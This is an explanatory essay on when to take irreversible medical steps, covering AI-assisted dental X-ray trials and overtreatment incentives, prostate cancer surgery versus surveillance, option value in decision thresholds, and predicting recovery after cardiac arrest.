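The mildest options are to monitor the tooth or paint it with fluoride varnish, and a dentist who does either can still drill next year. Sealing the damaged enamel with resin is a little harder to undo because the resin stays, but it removes little or no tooth. Drilling is permanent and can start a cycle of ever larger fillings. Root canal treatment is also permanent because the dentist removes the pulp.

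Whether to fill a lesion depends largely on its depth. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, had three dental radiologists in Amsterdam agree on a treatment for every surface between the teeth on 25 X-rays. The panel chose to monitor 87 of the 96 enamel lesions and fill only 2. Of the 52 lesions in the outer dentine, it chose to fill 35 and monitor 17. A dentist who overestimates the depth by one stage may therefore drill a tooth that needed only monitoring. The study's software marked where the lesions were but not how deep they went.

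Root canal treatment often starts with a dark patch on the radiograph, in the bone around the tip of the root, which can mean that the pulp is infected or dead. Boyer (2025), in *AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support Tools in Endodontic Education*, warns against assuming that every tooth with such a patch needs treatment. The dentist still has to examine the pulp. Boyer expects specialists to come under pressure from referring dentists to "treat the radiograph".

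### Two trials of one product

Two randomised trials compared dentists' decisions with and without dentalXrai Pro, a commercial program. Falk Schwendicke, who co-founded the company behind it, was an author of both.

*Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (Pul, Tichy and colleagues, 2025) describes the later trial from Munich. In it, 30 dentists in Germany and Turkey looked for root-tip lesions on 50 panoramic X-rays. They read about half of the X-rays with the software's marks, and drew envelopes to determine which ones. Two experts had already identified the true lesions, in 106 of 1,251 teeth, using three-dimensional scans, which show lesions much more clearly.

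The earlier trial, by Mertens and colleagues in Berlin, was about decay. According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, 22 dentists each read 20 bitewings (X-rays that show the crowns of the back teeth), ten with the software and ten without. They could choose no treatment, a non-invasive treatment such as fluoride, a "microinvasive" one such as resin, or an invasive one such as a filling.

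| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Munich: lesions found | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Munich: healthy teeth wrongly diagnosed | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Munich: invasive treatment chosen | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Berlin: invasive treatment chosen, enamel decay | 17% | 24% |
| Berlin: invasive treatment chosen, early dentine decay | 55% | 66% |

In Munich, the software more than halved dentists' false positives, and the share of their positive diagnoses that were correct rose from 48.7% to 68.6%. Dentists missed over half of the lesions with or without the software, partly because flat X-rays don't show all of them.

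Pul and colleagues also describe a shift towards conservative treatment, but chance could easily explain the fall in invasive recommendations from 29.0% to 26.8% (p = 0.265). These percentages may understate the effect, though. Dentists made 1,450 diagnoses without the software and 1,095 with it. The percentages probably cover only the diagnosed teeth, because dentists diagnosed lesions in fewer than a tenth of all teeth. If so, invasive recommendations fell by about 30%, from roughly 420 to 290, mainly because dentists diagnosed fewer lesions.

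The 17 dentists with ten years' experience or less improved most at diagnosis. They made fewer false diagnoses, and their sensitivity rose from 44.0% to 49.1%. The seven dentists with more than fifteen years' experience also made fewer false diagnoses, but their sensitivity fell from 50.8% to 41.4%. Per 1,000 teeth like those in the trial, the senior dentists would make about 12 fewer false diagnoses and miss about 8 more lesions. If they treated every lesion they diagnosed, using the software would give a higher net benefit only at treatment thresholds above about 40%. That figure is rough because it comes from only seven dentists. The junior dentists made fewer errors of both kinds, so the software helped them at any threshold.

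In Berlin, the software raised sensitivity, chiefly for enamel lesions, and made treatment more invasive. Both increases in the table were statistically significant. It is harder to tell how many of the extra fillings were wrong. The Amsterdam panel would have filled 2% of enamel lesions, so by its standard the Berlin dentists chose to fill far too many even without the software, and the software made this worse. But the panel would have filled 67% of lesions in the outer dentine, almost exactly the same share as the Berlin dentists did with the software. This comparison is rough because the X-rays were different.

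The software didn't significantly improve the detection of dentine lesions, so the dentists may have drilled more of the lesions they would have found anyway. A coloured mark could plausibly make a doubtful lesion look more definite.

*Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection* (Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues, 2022) used the Berlin results to simulate the back teeth of 31-year-olds over the rest of their lives. Teeth lasted an average of 49 years with or without the software, and treatment cost about €330 either way. The extra drilling cancelled out any benefit of earlier detection.

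### Why the effects differed

Programs for detecting decay tend to make dentists find more lesions, whereas Pul and colleagues' software made dentists find fewer. The first explanation they offer is the software's operating point, the balance between sensitivity and specificity that its cut-off produces.

But the Amsterdam study, which used a later version of the same product to detect decay, got the opposite of the Berlin result. The software alone was very cautious, with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 99%. When general dentists used it, their sensitivity fell from 72% to 64% and their specificity rose from 92% to 97%. The radiologists' results shifted in the same directions, though their specificity changed less. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues conclude that readers drifted towards the software's pattern of detection. They also found that readers became more confident, including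 when they were wrong. Everyone read the X-rays first without the software and then with it at least four weeks later, so practice might account for some of the change.

Drift explains the Munich results less well. In an earlier test on root-tip lesions, the software had a specificity of 87%, compared with 95.7% for the Munich dentists working alone. If they had simply copied software that performed this way, they would have made more false diagnoses. The software may have done better on the Munich X-rays, or the dentists may have taken the absence of a mark as a reason to dismiss a doubtful spot.

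*The ADEPT study* randomly assigned 23 dentists to work with or without AssistDent, a program that prompts them to look at possible enamel decay. Dentists with the program found 75.8% of the lesions, compared with 44.3% for the others, but they also saw decay on 14.6% of healthy surfaces, compared with 3.7%. On the study's 65 lesions and 241 healthy surfaces, that is about 20 more lesions found and 26 more false alarms. By the net benefit formula, the program is worth using only if the treatment threshold is below about 44%, and lower still where decay is rarer. The threshold for fluoride varnish is probably well below that, because varnish does little harm to a healthy tooth, but the threshold for drilling may well be higher. The same program could therefore help patients whose dentist treats early decay with fluoride and harm those whose dentist fills it.

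The condition also matters, because decay tends to progress, which gives dentists a reason to act early, while a dark patch at a root tip is more ambiguous. The Munich dentists could also ask for more tests, and did in half of cases, whereas the Berlin trial had no such category. Still, software for root tips doesn't always make dentists more conservative. ADA News' *AI vs clinician assessment of endodontic treatment outcomes* describes a commercial program that was more sensitive but less specific than specialists at judging teeth after root canal treatment. The researchers wanted clinicians to stay involved to prevent unnecessary treatment.

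Experience affects the result, but not always as the Munich findings suggest. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss where a molar's roots divide. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with marks on the image and 84.4% with written advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. On some difficult teeth, students who saw the marks agreed more often with wrong ones, which looks like automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong). Beginners are probably the least able to reject a wrong mark, even though they have the most to learn from correct ones.

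### Hiding the prediction

*AI-initiated second opinions* (Dascalu, Ramezanzade and colleagues, 2024) proposes hiding the software's prediction from the dentist, so that the dentist can't copy it, and using it only to trigger a second opinion. If the dentist and the software agree, the dentist's decision stands. If they disagree, another dentist, who doesn't see the prediction either, makes the final decision.

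The researchers tested the idea on 290 teeth with deep decay, where drilling can break through into the pulp. The cases came from an earlier trial that had assigned each tooth to one of two treatments. In one, dentists removed all the decay in a single visit, which exposed the pulp in 43 of 148 teeth. In the other, they left some decay over the pulp and removed it 8 to 12 weeks later, which exposed the pulp in 25 of 142 teeth.

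Twenty-five dental students predicted whether the treatment would expose the pulp. Dascalu and colleagues then simulated second opinions by substituting a randomly chosen classmate's answer whenever a student disagreed with the software, and repeated this 1,000 times. The students' average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed exposures, rose from 0.586 to 0.645. A majority vote of three students scored 0.608.

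The students disagreed with the software in 1,085 of 3,624 readings, so about 30% of cases would need a second dentist. That is less than a sixth of the extra opinions that majority voting requires, but still a lot of work for a small practice. The students took about 12 seconds per case, and a dentist responsible for a real patient would presumably take longer.

The software alone scored 0.71, so always following it would have scored higher than the scheme. Dascalu and colleagues accept the lower score because, under the scheme, the software's errors can't directly mislead anyone, and because students in an earlier experiment hadn't improved significantly when they saw its predictions. Even perfect software would have raised the scheme's score only to 0.729, since the second student was often wrong as well. If the dentist and the software make the same mistake, nobody asks for another opinion.

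In a real clinic, a dentist asked to get a second opinion could infer that the software disagreed, so its prediction wouldn't stay completely hidden. The second dentist could infer this too, unlike the students in the simulation, who all answered independently. The delay and expense of a second opinion are easiest to justify before an irreversible step. A practice could require one only when the dentist wants to drill and the software disagrees, though that wouldn't help catch lesions the dentist had missed.

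### Payment and sales claims

The dentists in these experiments were reading X-rays for research, so they earned no fee for recommending a filling. In practice, many dentists earn more when they treat more, which was a problem before AI. In an investigation by KFF Health News and CBS News, ten experts said they had each seen multiple patients whose dentists had recommended a full mouth of implants that the experts judged unnecessary. It is impossible to say exactly how widespread such treatment is, according to The New Republic's *More Reasons to Hate the Dentist*.

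The worry is that AI gives dentists a more persuasive way to sell treatment. In *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Moezzi and Hofmann (2026) studied marketing by four dental AI companies. Pearl advertised increases in "case acceptance" (patients agreeing to recommended treatment) of 37% for deep cleaning, 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings. It also promised that its images would make treatment plans "harder for patients to question". Overjet makes a similar claim in the title of *Switch to the AI Platform That Improves Case Acceptance by 25%*. Moezzi and Hofmann chose material partly because it mentioned subjects like revenue, so they can't show how typical such claims are.

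Higher acceptance of treatment can be good, since some patients turn down crowns they need. So far, the evidence that it leads to needless treatment is mostly anecdotal. Landymore reports in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* that a dentist who used Pearl recommended four sessions of gum treatment, costing thousands of dollars, to the journalist Joanna Stern. Several other dentists thought better home care would be enough. Employees of dental practices also told Stern that their bosses checked the AI's findings and asked, "Why didn't you drill it?"

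Tanz (2026), Pearl's chief executive, replies in *AI in Dentistry* that the dentists all saw the plaque the software marked and disagreed only about how to treat it. That seems right about Stern's case, but the worry is about what dentists do with a correct mark. In *Dentistry's trust problem*, Pearl concedes that the charge of upselling "may sometimes be true" and puts the responsibility on the dentist. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, lists commercial pressure among what impairs clinicians' judgement, so the dentist's review isn't a dependable safeguard against that pressure.

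The companies also argue that the same software can expose overtreatment. Overjet began as a tool for insurers processing dental claims, according to MIT News. An insurer can use such software to check whether an X-ray supports the filling on the bill. Dentistry Today's *AI Helps Dental Insurers Find Waste and Fraud in Radiographs* reports Pearl's claim that pilots with insurers uncovered $3 billion to $6 billion of fraud.

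The Amsterdam study offers better support because it had no sponsor and its authors declared no conflicts of interest. With the software, general dentists mistakenly saw decay on about 3% of healthy surfaces, down from 8% without it. A patient or an insurer could use such a cautious program to challenge a doubtful filling. But the software also missed 45% of the lesions. Insurers save money when dentists treat less, and an insurer that refused to pay whenever the software found nothing would prevent some needless drilling but also leave some real decay to spread.

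## Early prostate cancer: operate now or wait

Doctors routinely offer men with early prostate cancer the option of monitoring it instead of treating it immediately. Whether to operate is one of the few irreversible decisions for which researchers have compared acting at once with waiting in a large randomised trial.

Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that the man dies of something else first, but others spread and kill. While the cancer is localised (still confined to the prostate), doctors can remove the gland or irradiate it. Either treatment may cure the cancer but can also do lasting damage to bladder, bowel or sexual function. Under active surveillance, doctors instead test the man regularly and treat him only if the cancer seems to be progressing. The wrong action is treating a man whose cancer would never have troubled him, and the missed action is waiting until a dangerous cancer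 has spread.

### The ProtecT trial after fifteen years

Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 British men in the ProtecT trial for a median of 15 years. The men were between 50 and 69 when they were diagnosed with localised cancer after a blood test for PSA, a protein that often rises in prostate cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to surgery, radiotherapy or "active monitoring", an early form of surveillance. Men being monitored had a PSA test every three months for a year and then every six to twelve months. A 50% rise in PSA within a year triggered a review, as did any concern from the patient or the doctor.

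| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Died of any cause | 22.8% | 21.2% | 21.1% |
| Cancer spread (metastases) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Started long-term hormone therapy | 12.7% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Urine leakage needing pads, years 7–12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
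| Leakage of faeces, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

The last three rows come from questionnaires the men filled in. By year 12, few men in any group could still have intercourse, so part of the sexual harm from surgery was losing that ability sooner.

Few men died of prostate cancer in any group, and chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.53). The three choices may still differ in safety. The death rate from prostate cancer was 34% lower with surgery than with monitoring, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% lower to 39% higher.

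Immediate treatment halved the risk of spread. Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra metastases they saw at ten years to cause extra deaths by fifteen, but those deaths did not occur. They attribute this to the slow course of the disease and probably to newer drugs. For every hundred men, surgery instead of monitoring prevented metastasis in about five and left about ten more wearing incontinence pads. Which choice is better depends on which outcome the man minds more.

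About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, and 61% had by the end of the study. Hamdy and colleagues note that many of the men who switched early did so without evidence that their cancer had progressed, probably because they or their doctors were anxious. Still, 24% of the monitored men were alive at the end and had never been treated for their cancer.

Age may matter too. Among men who were 65 or older at diagnosis, 5.9% of the monitored group died of prostate cancer, compared with about 3% of each treatment group. Among younger men, monitoring did as well as surgery. But the older men's figures are based on 12 deaths in the monitored group and 6 in each treatment group, and Hamdy and colleagues advise caution.

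These results don't fully apply to a man diagnosed today. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* points out that ProtecT's doctors had no modern MRI scans and relied mainly on PSA to follow the cancer. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that staff told the men their cancer might progress undetected under this monitoring and that they might miss the chance of a cure. Surveillance with better scans, offered only to men with confirmed low-risk cancer, should do better than ProtecT's monitoring, though the trial can't show by how much.

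### What software can predict from a biopsy

The choice is hard when doctors can't tell at diagnosis which cancers are dangerous, as was often the case in the ProtecT trial. More than three quarters of the men seemed to have low-risk disease when they joined, but newer classification methods put up to 34% of them at intermediate or high risk. Of the 488 men who had their prostate removed within a year, about a third turned out to have a higher-grade cancer than the biopsy had suggested. About half of the 104 men whose cancer spread had been in the lowest grade group at diagnosis.

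Pathologists assign the grade by looking at the biopsy under a microscope. Several companies and universities have trained software to analyze the same slides and predict the patient's outcome. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, allows the company Artera to market one such program, ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates a man's risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years. The authorization covers men aged 55 or over whose cancer hasn't spread and who are candidates for surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance. The FDA describes the program as an aid to doctors, for use with other clinical information and not for diagnosing cancer.

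Artera trained the program on 10,009 patients, mostly from clinical trials, and tested it on 886 others. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, a database entry that reproduces the regulator's review, gives these ten-year risks:

| Program's category | Distant metastasis | Death from prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| High | 28.1% | 10.2% |
| All 886 men | 8.1% | 2.3% |

That is a wide separation, and a man choosing between surgery and surveillance would want to know his category. But more than 70% of the men in the high category had no distant metastasis within ten years, and the confidence interval for the 28.1% runs from 19.4% to 37.5%. The test also included only 72 African American men, and those the program put in the low category had a metastasis risk of 9.0%, which is above the average for the whole study. In its decision summary, the FDA asks users to keep the small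 sample in mind. If the 9.0% is roughly right, a "low" result could falsely reassure African American men.

A more basic limitation is that the program doesn't estimate the benefit of treatment. A man deciding whether to have surgery needs to know his risk if he has it now and his risk if he waits. The program gives him a single prognosis, based on men who had various treatments. Under 10% of the training patients were on active surveillance, and the test group included men who had surveillance, radiotherapy or surgery.

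ProtecT's results can be used to fill the gap roughly. If the program's figures describe men under surveillance, and immediate treatment would halve their risk of metastasis, then treating a hundred men in the low category would prevent fewer than two metastases, and treating a hundred in the high category would prevent about 14. Surgery would also leave ten more men in every hundred wearing incontinence pads, so it looks like a poor choice for most of the first group and a reasonable one for many in the second. However, if most of the high-risk men had already been treated, the 28.1% is the risk that remained after treatment, and the calculation could be badly off.

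Other research has similar limits. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* reviews studies that compared AI with the risk groups in a widely used American guideline. Models that read scans generally ranked patients better, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.95 against 0.70 to 0.80 for conventional methods, though an AUC doesn't measure calibration. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* calls AI pathology promising but not fully ready for deployment, since much of the evidence comes from reanalyzing old trials.

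Some work deals more directly with the decision to operate or wait. In *Longitudinal outcome prediction of prostate cancer patients on active surveillance*, Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biopsy slides from men already under surveillance, to find those at high risk. A sample report from Artera compares a low-risk man with patients who had their prostate removed after being on surveillance, and gives his risk of "adverse pathology", meaning that the removed gland shows a more serious cancer. This feature isn't among the outputs in the regulator's review. The comparison also has a selection problem, because men who leave surveillance for surgery probably have worse cancers than men who stay on it.

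More AI programs for cancer won official backing in 2026, but for other uses. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that in May the agency cleared an Artera program that predicts the course of breast cancer. In October, NICE, which advises the English health service, recommended five programs that highlight possible cancer on prostate MRI scans, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026). Those five don't predict how a cancer will behave.

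### What the option to wait is worth

A man with early prostate cancer usually has to choose while still unsure how dangerous his tumour is, although he will probably know more later. The ordinary threshold formula does not account for what he may learn by waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that surgery now is worth 10 to a man if his tumour is aggressive and −6 if it is not, and that never operating is worth 0. If these are his only two options, the treatment threshold is a 6/(6 + 10), or 37.5%, probability that the tumour is aggressive.

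Now suppose he can wait a year, and that by then his doctors will know which kind of tumour he has. If it is aggressive, late surgery gains him 8, a little less than early surgery because some tumours will have spread. If it is harmless, he avoids surgery and loses nothing. With p as the probability that the tumour is aggressive, the two choices are worth:

Operate now: 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

Wait a year: 8p

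Operating now is better only when 16p − 6 > 8p, which means p > 75%. The threshold has doubled, although surgery is no more harmful than before.

A man with a 50% chance of an aggressive tumour is above the ordinary threshold. Surgery now is worth 2 to him, which is better than never having it. But waiting is worth 4, so his option value is 2.

The two lines also give a general rule. Let D be the cost of delay, which is the gain from early treatment minus the gain from late treatment. The threshold is then H/(H + D), where H is the harm of needless treatment. This is the 1975 formula with the benefit of treatment replaced by the benefit of treating *now instead of later*. In the example D is 2. If late surgery gained only 2, D would be 8 and the threshold would drop to 6/14, or about 43%, not far above where it started. (In a stroke, delay can cost far more than it does here.)

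The effect also shrinks if the patient can stop the early treatment. If the treatment were a drug, a man who turned out to have a harmless tumour could stop after a year, having lost 1 instead of 6. With waiting allowed, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The man with a 50% chance should then start at once, because starting is worth 4.5 to him and waiting is still worth 4. Depending on a man's value of p, the option to wait can add up to 3 to his prospects with surgery, but only up to about 0.7 with the drug.

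### Forests, aneurysms and patients who may recover

Economists applied this kind of reasoning to forests before anyone applied it to patients. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, presents a simplified version of a model that Arrow and Fisher published in 1974. In the model, someone can clear a forest for farmland now, or leave it standing and decide later. The value of the crops is known, but the forest may contain something valuable, such as rare genetic information, and clearing it now destroys the chance to find out. The usual comparison of expected benefits favours clearing too often, because it treats leaving the forest alone today as a decision to leave it alone forever.

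Even when a decision is uncertain and irreversible, waiting has option value in this model only if the decision-maker learns something from it. In the prostate example, I assumed the man's doctors would learn for certain whether his tumour was aggressive, but ProtecT's monitoring revealed much less. Suppose a year of tests identifies 70% of the aggressive tumours and raises a false alarm, followed by needless surgery, for 10% of the harmless ones. The aggressive tumours that the tests miss go untreated. Waiting is worth 5.6p − 0.6(1 − p), and the threshold for immediate surgery falls from 75% to about 55%. If the tests revealed nothing, the threshold would return to 37.5%.

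The OECD chapter also describes cases in which waiting has irreversible consequences. A government that delays action on climate change avoids costs it could never recover, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. Prostate cancer poses a similar problem because surgery and metastasis are both irreversible. Option value therefore favours whichever choice preserves better options for later, and that is not always delaying treatment.

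Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, applied the idea to abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst. They used methods that traders use to price options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell later. In their model, doctors check the patient at regular intervals, between which the patient's state may improve, worsen or stay the same. The calculation starts from the last check-up, where there is nothing left to wait for, and finds the best action for each possible state. It then moves back one check-up at a time, counting the value of waiting as the average value of the states that could come next.

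The result is two cut-offs for the expected benefit of treatment. The doctor discharges the patient below the lower cut-off, treats at once above the upper one, and keeps the patient under observation in between. This resembles Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for testing, with a period of waiting in place of the test.

In *Watchfully waiting*, Meyer and Rees (2012) modelled a patient's health as drifting up and down continuously and looked for the point at which a doctor should stop waiting and intervene. In most cases, more uncertainty about how the patient would develop made waiting more attractive. A doctor who waits can still intervene if the patient gets worse, and may avoid the treatment altogether if the patient does well.

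But this may not hold when the patient tends to improve anyway. The model allows for spontaneous recovery, and plausibly a patient who is steadily getting better will probably recover if nothing interferes. More uncertainty then makes a setback more likely without adding much to the chance of recovery. Prostate tumours rarely go away by themselves, so this exception probably matters more for other conditions. For prostate cancer, the more relevant limit is that tests may not resolve the uncertainty before the cancer spreads.

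### A new rule or more choices under the old one

A critic could say that this is only ordinary expected utility, with the addition of an action, "wait and then decide", that the two-way formula had left out. The OECD chapter quotes Freeman and colleagues making the same point about option value in general. For somebody who already plans each step in the best order, they write, "The calculation would be redundant because the best decision is already known."

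The critic is right about the mathematics, and this partly answers whether irreversibility changes the rule or only makes H larger. The rule still holds in this example, but a larger H is a poor way to express what has changed. With B at 10, a doctor would have to raise H from 6 to 30 to get a threshold of 75% from the two-way formula. If late surgery gained only 2, H would have to be 7.5. The surgery and its side effects are the same in both cases, so a number that changes from 30 to 7.5 can't be measuring how bad needless surgery is.

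If an analysis already includes waiting as a choice, adding a bonus for option value counts the same advantage twice.

A company that builds a cut-off for surgery into its software is assuming a certain quality of surveillance. If a hospital buys a better scanner and can catch progression earlier, delayed treatment becomes more effective, so the threshold for immediate surgery should rise even though the software's predictions haven't changed. A cut-off that suited the monitoring in ProtecT could lead to too many men having surgery today.

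### Who should set the threshold

Even with perfect data on surveillance, two men with the same tumour could have different thresholds. In the example, suppose that the 6 stands for the side effects of surgery, and that a man suffers them whether or not his tumour was aggressive. Removing an aggressive tumour is then worth 16 before side effects, or 14 after a year's delay. Changing how much the man minds the side effects gives:

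| Cost of side effects to the man | Threshold, now or never | Threshold if he can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 12 | 75% | 86% |

If each of these men has a 60% chance of an aggressive tumour, the first should have surgery now and the other two should wait. A program that recommended surgery to all three would be wrong about two of them, even if its probability estimate were accurate.

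In a *Nature Medicine* commentary, Birch, Creel and colleagues draw a general conclusion from disagreements like this. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) summarises their comparison of three designs. In the usual one, the doctor sees only a recommendation based on a fixed threshold, often one that programmers chose. The second sets the threshold from the patient's own values but leaves the doctor out. Birch and colleagues favour the third, in which the software also reports the probability so that the doctor can combine it with what the patient wants. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University likewise rejected the designs that left the doctor out.

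One proposal is to give patients a short questionnaire before the examination to find out what they want. It might ask whether they would rather risk complications from removing a benign tumour than risk missing a cancer. A patient who is very reluctant to have treatment might get a threshold of 90%, and one who mainly fears a missed cancer would get a lower threshold.

ArteraAI Prostate follows this advice only in part. It sorts men into low, intermediate and high categories by applying two fixed cut-offs to a raw score. Men in the lower two categories also get an individual percentage risk of metastasis. Men in the high category have the strongest case for immediate treatment, but they get only the label, even though a man at 20% might reasonably choose differently from a man at 50%. According to the FDA's summary, the application included no specific information on patients' perspectives.

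Reporting a probability may not be enough, because somebody still has to choose which probability to report, and that choice can steer the patient as much as a threshold does. Quoting a man's ten-year risk of death makes surveillance look safer than quoting his ten-year risk of metastasis, though both figures can be correct. Wynants and colleagues defend ready-made risk groups in emergencies, but their argument has little force here, because a man with early prostate cancer can usually take weeks to decide.

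*Claude, I have low-risk prostate cancer* (Elwyn, 2026) tells the story of Howard, a fit 72-year-old with a low-risk tumour. He is given a printed comparison of his options, which lists the same five-year survival for all of them. He photographs it and asks the AI model Claude whether it is accurate. Claude confirms the survival figure but points out that the sheet omits how often sexual problems and leakage occur, and that a man in his condition should look ten years ahead. Howard takes better questions to his surgeon and gets estimates for someone like him. By the end he understands the trade-off but hasn't decided.

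The proposal also assumes that patients have values a questionnaire can measure, but a man who has never been incontinent may have little idea how much he would mind it. His answer could depend on the wording, or on whether he has just heard the word "cancer". A question that weighs needless surgery against a missed cancer also leaves out the option to wait. In the table above, the man who minds side effects least has a threshold of 12.5% on that question, but his threshold should be 50% if he can wait.

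A defender of fixed thresholds could add that if each doctor sets the cut-off, similar patients may get different treatment depending on which doctor they see. But a doctor who can see the probability can still follow a standard threshold, so these objections don't justify hiding it. They suggest that the software should report the risks of each option over a stated number of years, and that the patient may need more than a questionnaire.

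### Regret and the 41 physicians

Djulbegovic and colleagues take a different approach to measuring values, which is to ask people how much they would regret each mistake. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, the decision-maker marks two scales, one for the regret of failing to give a treatment that would have helped and one for the regret of giving a harmful treatment that wasn't needed. The threshold is:

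Regret of needless treatment / (regret of needless treatment + regret of missed treatment)

A man who rates his regret over a missed cancer at 80 and over needless surgery at 40 has a threshold of 40/120, or 33%. If he rates them at 30 and 90, the threshold is 75%. The formula has the same form as the 1975 one, but its inputs are feelings about being wrong instead of estimates of benefit and harm. The method uses anticipated regret because most medical decisions can't be reversed by the time people feel it.

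The researchers gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, six written cases to see which threshold doctors follow. Three were about a possible clot in the lung and three about acute myeloid leukaemia. The cases stated the benefits and harms of treatment, and no further tests were available. The first case for each disease also gave the probability above which treatment was justified. The participants decided whether to treat and marked the regret scales.

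In the clot cases the probability of disease was always 50%, and only the benefits and harms changed:

| Benefit divided by harm | Calculated threshold | Chose to treat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 41 of 41 |
| 3 | 25% | 40 of 41 |
| 1 | 50% | 16 of 41 |

For the leukaemia patients, too, fewer participants chose treatment as the balance of benefits and harms worsened. This is decent evidence that doctors act as if they have a treatment threshold that changes with the stakes.

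The evidence that regret sets it is weaker. Across all six cases, participants' regret thresholds matched their decisions somewhat better than the calculated thresholds did, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). A third model, which mixes intuition with calculation, did best.

In the clot cases, regret matched more decisions than the calculated threshold only in the last row (31 versus 16). In that row, the probability and the calculated threshold were both 50%, so the calculation favored neither treating nor withholding treatment, yet the analysis counted all 25 participants who withheld treatment as going against it. Participants also rated their regret about the same cases they were deciding, so some may have decided first and given ratings to match.

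Even so, the experiment suggests that doctors won't necessarily apply a threshold just because they have been told what it is. Most participants said they understood formal decision analysis, but many still departed from the calculated answer. If software reports a probability and leaves the decision to the doctor, the threshold may come from the doctor's regret instead of the patient's. A surgeon may dread a missed cancer more than a patient's incontinence, while the patient may dread incontinence more.

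A clinic could ask the patient to mark the scales himself. For early prostate cancer, it would need to add a third scale for how much he would regret waiting if the cancer spread in the meantime.

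## Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

A patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest can't say which outcome they fear more, and withdrawing life support leads to their death. A man with early prostate cancer can tell his doctors what he prefers, and he can usually wait while they find out more.

About 80% of patients whose hearts doctors restart remain comatose, and nearly two-thirds die because their brains went without oxygen for too long, according to *Impact of the 2021 European Resuscitation Council-European Society of Intensive Care Medicine*. Only a minority of these deaths are brain death, in which the whole brain has permanently stopped working. Most happen after doctors predict a poor recovery and withdraw life support, such as the ventilator. Doctors can err by withdrawing support from a patient who would have recovered (a wrong action), or by continuing it for a patient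 who won't recover or will survive in a condition they would have refused (a missed action).

### How doctors predict recovery

Doctors look for signs of severe brain damage in four ways. At the bedside, they shine a light into the patient's eyes, touch the cornea to see whether the patient blinks, and watch for continuous jerking of the body. They record the brain's electrical activity with an EEG, where the worst patterns are a nearly flat trace (suppression) and a flat trace broken by short bursts of activity (burst suppression). In a related test, they send an electrical pulse into the wrist and check whether a signal reaches the surface of the brain. CT and MRI scans can show swelling and dead tissue. A blood test measures neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that leaks out of dying nerve cells.

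*Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* gives the usual timing of the main signs, and how many of the patients who do badly have them:

| Sign | When to look | Patients with a poor outcome who have it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression or burst suppression on EEG | From 24 hours | About 30% at 24 hours, 20% at 36 hours |
| No brain response to a pulse at the wrist | From 24 hours | 30–65% |
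| Continuous jerking for over 30 minutes | Within 72 hours | 5–40% |
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | From 72 hours | About 20% |
| Extensive damage on MRI | Days 2–7 | 35–90% |

In most studies, these signs had a false positive rate of zero, meaning that no patient who recovered had shown them. They can still mislead, because sedatives weaken reflexes and flatten the EEG, and burst red blood cells also release NSE. In a trial substudy of 845 patients, local doctors' readings of the two worst EEG patterns had a specificity of 93%, meaning that the doctors reported one of these patterns in about 7% of the patients who recovered.

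### The 2025 European guideline

Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues review that substudy, among other evidence, in the current European guideline, *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (2025). They recommend waiting at least 72 hours after the heart restarts, then assessing only patients who aren't awake and obeying commands. Doctors can do most of the tests earlier but should draw no conclusions from them until then. They must also rule out other explanations for the coma, especially sedatives. Even propofol, which wears off quickly, usually takes at least 24 hours to clear.

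A poor outcome is likely if the patient has at least two of six signs: the five in the table (with CT as an alternative to MRI) and an NSE level above 60 micrograms per litre at 48 or 72 hours. If there are no unfavourable signs, doctors look for favourable ones, such as a patient who pulls away from pain, a normal NSE level or a nearly normal EEG. In one study, more than 80% of patients with two favourable signs and no unfavourable ones recovered well. If the signs predict neither a good nor a poor outcome, the outcome is "indeterminate", and doctors should keep observing the patient and repeat the assessment.

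Sometimes the signs conflict. In one study of 2,245 patients, 104 had one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable one, and 33 of them recovered well. In another study, 11% of such patients recovered. The 2021 version of the guideline advised caution and repeated tests in these cases. Nolan and colleagues write that all the methods "must point in the same direction to be trusted".

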